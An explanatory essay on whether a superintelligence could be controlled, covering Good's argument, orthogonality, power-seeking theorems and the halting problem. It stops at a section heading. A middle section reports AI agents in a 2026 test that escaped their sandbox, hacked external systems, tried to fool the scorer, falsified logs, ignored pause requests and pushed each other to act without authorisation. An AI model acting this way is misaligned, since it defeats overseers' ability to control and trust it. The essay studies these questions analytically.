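# Can a superintelligence be controlled, and is the intelligence explosion a well-posed scenario?

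## What are superintelligence, control and an intelligence explosion?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then help build still more capable ones. People disagree about whether humans could keep control of a superintelligence if they built one. They also disagree about whether "intelligence explosion" is a clear enough notion to reason from, and about what would have to be true for one to happen.

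### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

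The argument is only a few lines long, but it has three steps, and people who reject it do so at different places.

The definition supposes that some machine surpasses people at all intellectual work, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reads the passage as making most sense if there is one unambiguous thing called general intelligence, and if machines can have it in the same sense as people. A number of critics doubt both assumptions.

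The next claim is that designing machines is itself intellectual work, which is hard to deny. But building a new AI system also takes chips, electricity and time for experiments, which design work alone does not supply.

The last step goes from "better machines" to an explosion, and here the argument has a gap. Suppose that the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, the next 1.5, the next 1.75, and so on, with each gain half the size of the gain before it. Every machine in the series designs a better one, and none of them ever reaches 2. To get growth without limit, or even very fast growth, one has to add something about how large the gains are and how quickly they come. Thorstad is willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level. His criticism falls almost entirely on the assumptions about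 growth. (Authors also disagree about how autonomous the loop must be before it counts as "recursive self-improvement", and how fast the growth must be before it counts as an explosion.)

People who quote the passage often leave out that Good was in favour of the prospect. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He also raised the question of control, writing that the machine would be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

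### Superintelligence

Later writers tend to borrow their definition of superintelligence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he had in mind include social skills and general wisdom as well as creative work in science. He left open what the intellect is made of (it could be a single computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue) and whether it has conscious experiences.

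According to Bostrom, companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Under Bostrom's definition, the control problem is largely new. If organisations counted as superintelligences, it would be an old problem with some partial solutions, because people already use laws, audits and elections to deal with organisations that outperform any single person.

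Bostrom's definition doesn't say how much smarter "much smarter" is, or give a unit for measuring it. Thorstad collects some attempts to be more specific: the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set a minimum of two to three orders of magnitude above the human level, and the philosopher David Chalmers considered a machine at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. But it is unclear what a system with a hundred times human intelligence would have a hundred times as much of. Bostrom's wording at least allows a comparison field by field.

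No AI system in use in October 2026 is a superintelligence by that test. The most capable ones can do part of the work of AI research, but they do not far exceed the best people in practically every field. They can also fail in ordinary ways. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, July 2026) lists cases in which AI agents at Amazon Web Services accidentally shut down codebases they were working on, and one in which the chip company AMD badly overestimated how well the AI model Claude could write code.

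### Three things that "control" can mean

Chin and colleagues complain that even authors who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control, which leaves unclear what people would lose. Controlling a system might mean at least three things: dictating everything it does, being able to stop or correct it, or getting the outcome one wanted, whatever the system does along the way.

Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company and one of its truck drivers throughout their paper. The company sets the route and the schedule, but the driver decides how to drive and unload the packages. The company can get the parcels delivered on time without dictating the driver's actions. If bad weather closes a road, the company can give the driver a new task, send the goods another way or cancel the delivery.

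Suppose the driver's phone is dead. The company can no longer call the truck back, but on a clear day a competent driver still delivers the parcels. If instead the phone works and every road is closed, the company can stop the truck at any time, but it can't deliver the parcels.

Chin and colleagues propose their own definition, based on outcomes, in which being in control means being able to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because the sun will rise whatever anyone does. Winning the lottery without cheating is physically possible, but nobody can do it reliably. Travelling faster than light is excluded because it is not a plausible goal.

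They then list what control in this sense requires. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail. The system must sense, decide and intervene in a working loop, as a thermostat does when it measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on or off. It must also have enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in its surroundings, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety. A heater that cannot keep a room warm in a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Finally, if several parts or people are involved, their goals must fit together well enough.

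People can therefore lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence. Such courts become worse at deciding cases correctly, although no machine has taken over their job and anyone with access to the machines can still switch them off. They conclude that AI far below superintelligence can already reduce people's control, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. That seems right, but it follows fairly directly from the breadth of the definition, and it leaves open whether people could stop a superintelligence that was doing something they did not want.

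Most of the literature on superintelligence is about control in the narrower sense, meaning people's ability to set what a system does, notice when it departs from that, and correct or stop it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy divides this control into four kinds. The narrower sense is more useful for judging proofs and safety methods because it concerns a particular system and a particular group of people. But Chin and colleagues reasonably object that authors often move from losing control of an AI system to losing the ability to shape the world without explaining how one would lead to the other. For example, a chess program that nobody could switch off would be out of control in the narrower sense but would pose very little threat.

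### Alignment and containment

Alignment is different from control, which is about what people can do to the system. A system is aligned if it has the goals that its developers or users intend.

A driver who dislikes the delivery company, but whom it tracks constantly and can recall at any moment, is under control without being aligned. A driver who cares about delivering the parcels on time and has lost all contact with the depot is aligned for that day's purposes, but outside the company's control. Alignment requires the company's and the driver's goals to agree only where they affect each other. Chin and colleagues note that the company has no reason to care whether the driver is also learning the guitar, as long as that happens outside working hours.

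Alignment and control can substitute for each other up to a point, which may be why authors conflate them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell presents control largely as a problem of alignment, that is, of making highly capable systems act reliably on human intentions. Chin and colleagues treat alignment as one ingredient of control. Keeping the terms apart makes it possible to ask whether anyone can still intervene if a system's goals turn out to be wrong.

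There is also a trade-off between control and the ability to handle unexpected situations. A company that gives its drivers more discretion will cope better with closed roads and missing addresses, but the drivers will also have more opportunities to act against its interests. Chin and colleagues describe how, in organisations generally, rules that force agreement tend to reduce what the people or systems under them can handle. This applies fairly strongly to a superintelligence, since people would build one to do things they could not have worked out for themselves.

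Containment is narrower than control. It means preventing a system from acting on the outside world whenever the action would do harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) gives a strict definition, under which a superintelligent machine is containable if some strategy blocks its actions when there is reason to predict that they will harm humans, and allows them otherwise. Sealing a machine in concrete prevents all the harm it might do, but doesn't count as containment under this definition because it also blocks harmless actions.

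### Bostrom's list of methods

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom treated control as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) relies on someone else (the agent) to act in their interest but cannot be sure that the agent will. The familiar version arises between a project's sponsor and the employees who carry it out. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, which summarises the relevant chapter, adds that AI creates a new version between developers and the system they have built. Bostrom argued that watching how the system behaves is not enough to show that it will act in the developers' interest, so he looked for other methods and sorted them into two classes. As Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014) explains, capability control limits what the system can do, so that it poses no threat whatever its motives are,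 while motivation selection tries to make sure that its motives are benevolent, or at least harmless.

| Class | Method | What the developers do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability control | Boxing | Restrict the system's physical and informational contact with the outside world |
| Capability control | Incentives | Arrange its surroundings so that cooperating pays, for example through rewards that people control |
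| Capability control | Stunting | Run it on inferior hardware or give it limited data |
| Capability control | Tripwires | Test it without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses a set boundary |
| Motivation selection | Direct specification | Program ethical rules or values into it |
| Motivation selection | Domesticity | Give it goals that limit how much of the world it tries to affect, as with a system that only answers questions |
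| Motivation selection | Indirect normativity | Give it a procedure for working out the right values, instead of the values themselves |
| Motivation selection | Augmentation | Start with a mind that already has good motives, such as a human one, and make it more intelligent |

Bostrom was not confident in most of these methods. A boxed system must interact with the world somehow to be useful. A stunted one may be too limited to be useful, and a strong system may infer a great deal from little information. Alfonseca and colleagues recount two more of his worries. A system under an incentive scheme may not trust people to deliver the reward, and one whose directly specified task is to maximise happiness in the world might find it more efficient to destroy all life on earth and run fast computer simulations of happy thoughts.

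A more general objection in *Superintelligence 13* is that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence. They do not give anyone a safe way to use its full abilities, and sooner or later a less careful developer will build a system without the restrictions. On this view, capability control is like slowing down AI research, because it gives people more time to find a better solution. The guide adds that this may be too pessimistic, since a restricted system might still be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation. It also mentions an approach from the economist Robin Hanson that fits neither class comfortably. He argues that shared values matter less than whether AI systems live under the same social institutions as people and use those institutions to keep the peace among themselves. He thinks people trust their neighbours on much the same basis,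 without being sure that they share the neighbours' values.

### Why people argue about the two together

Control and the intelligence explosion come up together because each makes the other seem more pressing. An explosion would be a route to superintelligence, and it would leave people little time to test and fix each new system before the next one arrived. Control methods also have to prevent self-improvement, and Bostrom thought it hard to limit a system enough that it cannot improve itself out of its developers' control but is still useful. Some reconstructions of the case that AI threatens human existence combine both ideas in a single premise. The online summary *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk) describes a philosophy paper whose "singularity claim" is that artificial superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control.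 But someone could accept half of that claim and reject the other half. People might build a superintelligence over decades, without an explosion, and still be unable to stop it, or an explosion might produce a system that shuts down when told to.

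## Could one system be both dangerous and uncontrollable?

To worry about superintelligence in particular, it isn't enough to believe that some future machines will be dangerous and that others will be hard to stop. Both have to be true of the same machine. The usual argument that they could be has four premises:

1. People may one day build a system whose abilities far exceed their own.
2. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. (This is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom stated in 2012.)
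3. Whatever a system's final goal is, the system will usually do better at it if it has more resources and stays switched on. A capable system is therefore likely to seek resources and avoid shutdown. (This is the instrumental convergence thesis.)
4. A system whose abilities far exceed people's could defeat the measures they take to stop it.

The conclusion is that people may build a system that does them great harm and that they can't stop.

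A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues as a step towards something else. The danger comes from premises 2 and 3 together. Orthogonality allows a very intelligent system to have a final goal that leaves out everything people care about, but such a goal can be harmless in itself, like wanting to prove a theorem. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that is given the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and turns the whole planet into computing hardware to help with the proof. The harm in his example comes from the machine's instrumental goal of acquiring resources.

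The uncontrollability comes from premises 3 and 4. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. Nobody has to program it to protect itself, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. The robot therefore has a reason to resist shutdown, and under premise 4 a superintelligence would also have the means. The argument depends on instrumental convergence more than on any other premise, because it explains both the harm and the resistance.

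Orthogonality alone establishes little. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending it as a bare theoretical possibility and then using it as if it meant that hostile AI was likely. Bostrom's original arguments were against a very strong link between intelligence and motivation. They show that a superintelligence need not be kind, but not that it probably won't be. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, works from a more careful version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which adds claims about likelihood. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be feasible to build powerful systems that pursue goals, that people will have strong incentives to do so, and that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He argues that some of the misaligned systems will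 then seek power over people, and that this will scale up until humanity has permanently and catastrophically lost all of its power.

### Müller and Cannon's objection

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises, the "singularity claim" (about superintelligence escaping human control) and the orthogonality thesis. They think each premise is true when read charitably, but argue that these readings use "intelligence" in different senses.

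People who argue that a superintelligence would be out of control have in mind general intelligence, like that of humans but much greater. But when they explain orthogonality, the idea that intelligence varies independently of goals, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. This skill clearly does vary independently of goals, since a stronger chess computer and a weaker one have the same goal. But if the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

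Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them on ethical grounds, as people sometimes do. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that there are better things to do. Defenders of orthogonality would have to say that the system couldn't reflect on its goals, or wouldn't, or would never revise them, or would revise them and then not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon say that all four go against what humans do.

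Suppose instead that both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Superhuman systems of this kind already exist. AlphaZero plays chess and Go far better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, a game-playing system would have to recognize facts outside the game, such as that it needs electricity, that its opponent has a psychology, and that it can't win while switched off. Müller and Cannon call this changing the frame. They compare it to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. They think it would be arbitrary to suppose that a system could widen its frame far enough to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not far enough to ask whether winning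 at Go is worth a robbery.

They also consider adding a premise. One candidate is that no goal is better than any other, so a superintelligence would have nothing to find out by reflecting. Another is that a system could know what was right and have no motivation to do it. They rule out neither, but say each needs a defence that the literature hasn't supplied.

### Understanding a goal without adopting it

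The main reply is that a system can understand what people meant, and what they think is right, without being motivated by it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, explains how this could happen. Suppose a superintelligent system has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard for comparing the two, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching to ecosystems would mean fewer paperclips, so the system keeps its goal.

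An AI that maximizes paperclips would change its goal in exceptional cases, when doing so would get it the most paperclips. For example, a more powerful AI could threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI rewrites its goal, and offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. Häggström therefore accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals and sometimes would, and denies only that reflection would often lead it to change them.

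This also answers the charge that the line is arbitrary. A Go-playing system has a reason to think about its power supply, because it needs power to win. It may also have a reason to think about ethics, for instance to predict how people will react to a robbery. But Häggström distinguishes thinking about a moral claim from accepting it as a guide to action. The system could agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments and carry on anyway, because its goal is to win games, not to keep the commandments.

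Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them (cognitivism), and knowing them compels the agent to act on them (internalism). He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. Even if they are, humans might not be safe. If the objective truth were that only the total amount of pleasure matters, a superintelligence that acted on it might convert human brains into something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

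The remaining objection is about design. Häggström's mechanism works for a system that has one stable final goal and judges everything by it. He admits that this is somewhat circular, since he treats any system that gave up paperclips for something worthier as never having been a true paperclip maximiser. He also doubts whether people have final goals at all. So the reply shows that a system could be highly capable and indifferent to people without contradiction, but not that intelligence makes such a system likely. The verbal problem is easier to fix. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom, and if wisdom includes choosing good goals, then orthogonality fails by definition. But premise 4 requires only a system that predicts, plans and acts much better than the people trying to stop it, whether or not it is wise.

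### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers suspect that people who talk about power-seeking machines are projecting human instincts onto software. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a simple model of an agent making choices. It has a finite number of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. Optimal policies represent highly intelligent agents.

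Power, in this model, is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s*, the definition is

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, and *V*\* is the most that an agent starting there can earn. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent doesn't control where it starts. It then averages the difference over many possible reward functions and rescales the result so that it stays finite. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can either stay put or move to one other state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

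The theorems then establish what is true for "most" reward functions, in a special sense. Shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. A claim holds for most reward functions if it is true for at least half of every such set.

For example, an agent might care only about its long-run average reward and be able to end up in one of three states: shutdown, A or B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of them, so staying on is optimal in the other four. With 99 alternatives to shutdown, and a different reward for each state, shutdown would be optimal in only one arrangement in a hundred. The agent would usually avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct, because most arrangements put the highest reward on another state.

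Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this. If one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions. Under some further conditions, actions that keep more options open also tend to be optimal. Agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up in any particular resting state, so they tend to avoid a shutdown state they can't leave. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive, even though most of them are unlike the game's real score.

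But an action that leads to more POWER isn't always more likely to be optimal. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, yet the first has only a 1/3 probability of being optimal. This is possible because POWER measures how well the agent can do on average, and an action can lead to a higher average while being the best choice less often.

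The 2019 paper lists other limits. The results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, and even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. Designers also try to choose good reward functions instead of shuffling them at random. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER leads an agent to disempower anyone else.

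### From the theorems to trained models

Thorstad argues that the theorems prove much less than the argument requires. He separates three claims that are often called instrumental convergence. The weakest is that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger one is that a wide range of agents would actually pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the strongest supports the conclusion that AI threatens human existence. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

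Even if the theorems do show that agents tend to avoid shutdown, avoiding shutdown is different from disempowering people. Shutdown avoidance is mainly relevant to the objection that people could just switch off a system that was already trying to take over, and it gives no reason to think that a system would try to take over in the first place.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how one counts states. Suppose that designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. The same theorems imply that most agents would enter Dreamland. In the example with A and B, replacing shutdown with ten such states would put the highest reward in Dreamland in ten arrangements out of twelve. Either designers have an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland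 states are all much the same, in which case counting states was never a good guide to its behaviour. This seems a serious problem for any attempt to derive a real probability from the theorems.

Thorstad's last objection bears most directly on trained AI systems. He argues that even if most shuffled versions of an agent's values would favour avoiding shutdown, this is little evidence about the agent's actual values unless training could easily have produced the shuffled ones. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a possible set of values, but it wasn't by luck that he ended up without them. The model contains no training process, so it can't be used to work out which values are likely. Elstner makes a similar point in a forum discussion of later theorems in the same line of work. He says they describe what happens when someone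 selects from a whole collection of possible agents. He adds that work by Victoria Krakovna, which extends the theorems towards trained agents, gives more support to claims about particular ones.

So the theorems are a good argument against the view that only a machine with human-like instincts would resist shutdown, but they are poor evidence about what any given model will do.

Thorstad accepts that training sometimes goes wrong. Researchers trained one agent to minimise the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But he argues that these examples rely on very simple systems and that language models understand human morality much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly,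 and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that it understands the moral objection, but much weaker evidence of how it would act, since Häggström's paperclip maximiser could have given the same answer. Thorstad's paper dates from June 2026, and a much better test of conduct came a month later.

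### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account on 26 August and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

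The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a known software weakness to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on it, using several models, with weaker safeguards than on its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. An unreleased research model, similar in scale to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for most of what followed.

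Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help in a software store that the agents shared, and others found it. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

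METR concluded that the agents' attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, they weren't after the answers, because within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. Agents also researched how to falsify records of their own actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. None of this improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check.

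The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. From 13 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the test runs. OpenAI later quarantined the research model's weights and delayed some of its training runs.

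The agents' recorded reasoning bears on Häggström's dispute with Müller and Cannon. One agent wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be outside the intended scope, but added "Yet goal solution." METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was out of scope. Written reasoning may not show what caused an action, and these agents were not superintelligent. Still, their behaviour looks very much like that of a system that understands a rule but isn't motivated to follow it.

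Häggström's picture of a stable final goal fits this case less well. OpenAI reports that agents adopted goals from one another, and that some stopped working on their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for the group. When one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, another sent it a "GO" with a six-minute deadline. So Müller and Cannon may be right that systems able to step outside a task don't hold their goals fixed, but here the change made the agents' behaviour worse.

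The incident supports Thorstad's middle claim, that capable agents will in practice pursue things like access and resources as a means to other ends. It also undercuts his suggestion that serious failures of training mostly occur in very simple systems. It doesn't support his strongest claim, because the agents were trying to pass a test and nothing in their behaviour suggests that they sought power over people. They also didn't act as a single well-organised mind. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but agents also blocked each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Yet METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so testing one agent at a time would have understated what the group could do.

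The agents clearly exceeded their authorised scope, and for a long time the people responsible didn't grasp what was happening. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a first note for others. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't know what it meant. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the shared store, which wiped the messages. By 8 July, the day the rebuilt store was in service, agents had set up a new message board and regained access to the internet. The correction failed, but the people who made it didn't yet understand the problem.

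OpenAI's account describes people who noticed too late, not people who tried to shut the agents down and failed. How the agents were stopped is also the part of the account with the least independent confirmation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the attack on OpenAI's own network and the eventual shutdown. (METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later.) OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says the report notes any redactions important to its conclusions. To analyse the roughly 1,300 transcripts they had, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable.

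OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get". Such extrapolations call for caution because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues, evidence for one step towards a catastrophe doesn't automatically support the remaining steps. The incident is strong evidence that agents will break rules they understand in pursuit of a goal, and that they can do so for days before anyone responds. But the July agents were never shown to keep going after people understood what they were doing and tried to stop them, which is what Premise 4 requires.

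## Does computability theory prove that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because there are mathematical limits on what any computer can work out. Their theorem is correct and fairly easy to follow, but it concerns a checker that has to judge every possible program. Critics doubt that containing a superintelligence requires such a checker.

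### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 halts, while a program that starts at 1 and keeps adding 1 doesn't. The halting problem is to find one algorithm that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly determines whether the program halts on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such algorithm exists.

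To see why, suppose that someone has one, and call it Halts(*p*, *x*), where *p* is a program and *x* is its input. They could use it to write a new program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program *p* and follows two steps:

1. Compute Halts(*p*, *p*), which is whether *p* halts when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is yes, loop forever. If the answer is no, stop.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and it stops if Halts predicts that it will loop forever. Halts is wrong either way, so no algorithm can always predict correctly whether a program will stop. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question like this undecidable because no algorithm gives the right answer on every input.

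A problem about programs is undecidable when no single algorithm answers it correctly for every program and input. For any one program and input, either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct, and the difficulty is finding out which. Halting is also easier to confirm than to rule out. If a program halts, running it will eventually show this, but a program still running after a million steps might halt on the next one.

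### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same obstacle applies to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, which can be easy to check, such as whether the program is shorter than 100 lines.

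Suppose a checker could tell, for any program, whether it doubles every number it receives. To find out whether some program *T* halts on an input *I*, one could write a new program that takes a number *n*, runs *T* on *I*, ignores the result and outputs 2*n*. The new program doubles every number if *T* halts on *I*, and never outputs anything if *T* runs forever. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A similar argument works for other behaviours.

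### The proof about harm

Alfonseca and colleagues use this trick with harm in place of doubling. They suppose a function Harm(*R*, *D*) exists, where *R* is a program and *D* is its input. For a superintelligence, *D* would be the state of the world. Harm returns "true" if running *R* on *D* would harm people and "false" otherwise. A second function, Control(*R*, *D*), blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise.

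They then define a program called HaltHarm(*T*, *I*), which has two steps:

1. Run the program *T* on the input *I*.
2. Run HarmHumans(), a procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.

The proof goes as follows:

- *T* runs in isolation from the outside world, so step 1 harms nobody.
- If *T* halts on *I*, HaltHarm goes on to step 2 and harms people. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches step 2.
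- HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when *T* halts on *I*.
- If Harm worked for every program and input, anyone could apply it to HaltHarm and learn whether *T* halts on *I*, for any *T* and *I* they liked.
- Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so Harm can't exist.

A perfect version of Control can't exist either, because people could find out whether a run was harmful by seeing whether Control allowed it.

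The paper first connects the proof to superintelligence in Assumption 2, which is that a superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and that the language it runs in includes at least one operation like HarmHumans(). From this, Alfonseca and colleagues conclude as a corollary that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem.

The argument needs Assumption 2 because without it, one could reply that people only need to check one program, the superintelligence itself. But if that program carries out whatever instructions it finds in its input, and some instructions would make it harm people, then no algorithm can tell which inputs are dangerous, even though the program never changes. Similarly, no algorithm can determine, for every file that someone might run on an ordinary laptop, whether the file will eventually erase the disk.

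Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not even know when a superintelligence has arrived, because displaying superintelligence is a property of a program's behaviour too. Like the main result, this rules out only a test that works on every program. People can still examine a particular machine and see what it can do.

### The busy beaver

Alfonseca and colleagues use a puzzle about Turing machines to show how hard such questions are in practice. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time, and has a fixed number of internal states. The busy beaver is the machine that leaves the most non-blank symbols on the tape, among all machines with *n* states and two symbols that eventually halt when started on a blank tape.

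A related record is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. No algorithm can compute this number for every *n*. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, because we could run a machine for that many steps and, if it was still running, conclude that it would never halt.

When Alfonseca and colleagues published their paper in 2021, mathematicians knew the answer only for machines with up to four states. The best known five-state machine, from 1989, took 47,176,870 steps and left 4,098 symbols, but there were about 40 others that nobody had proved would run forever. Alfonseca and colleagues reason that determining whether a superintelligence will harm people should be harder than answering a question about such tiny machines.

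Mathematicians have since settled the five-state case. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, report that the 1989 machine holds both records. Their online collaboration finished the proof in spring 2024, using Coq, a program that checks each step of a proof. They had to determine whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Most of the work went into "deciders", algorithms that each settle a large family of machines, but 13 machines needed individual proofs. One of these behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps before it falls into a loop. Xu (2024) devoted a whole paper, *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, to proving that another never halts, and the Coq version of that proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

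This weakens the illustration, because the collaboration settled every five-state machine without a universal decider. But that took a large group of people two years, and six-state machines look much harder. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than an exponential tower of twos whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. Whether some other six-state machines halt seems to depend on hard, unsolved mathematics.

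A given set of axioms may not be enough to prove whether a particular program halts. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds one. If those axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel's implies that the axioms can't prove that it does. Researchers built the machine to have this property, so it provides little evidence about an AI system whose developers are trying to make it easy to check.

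### One program or every program

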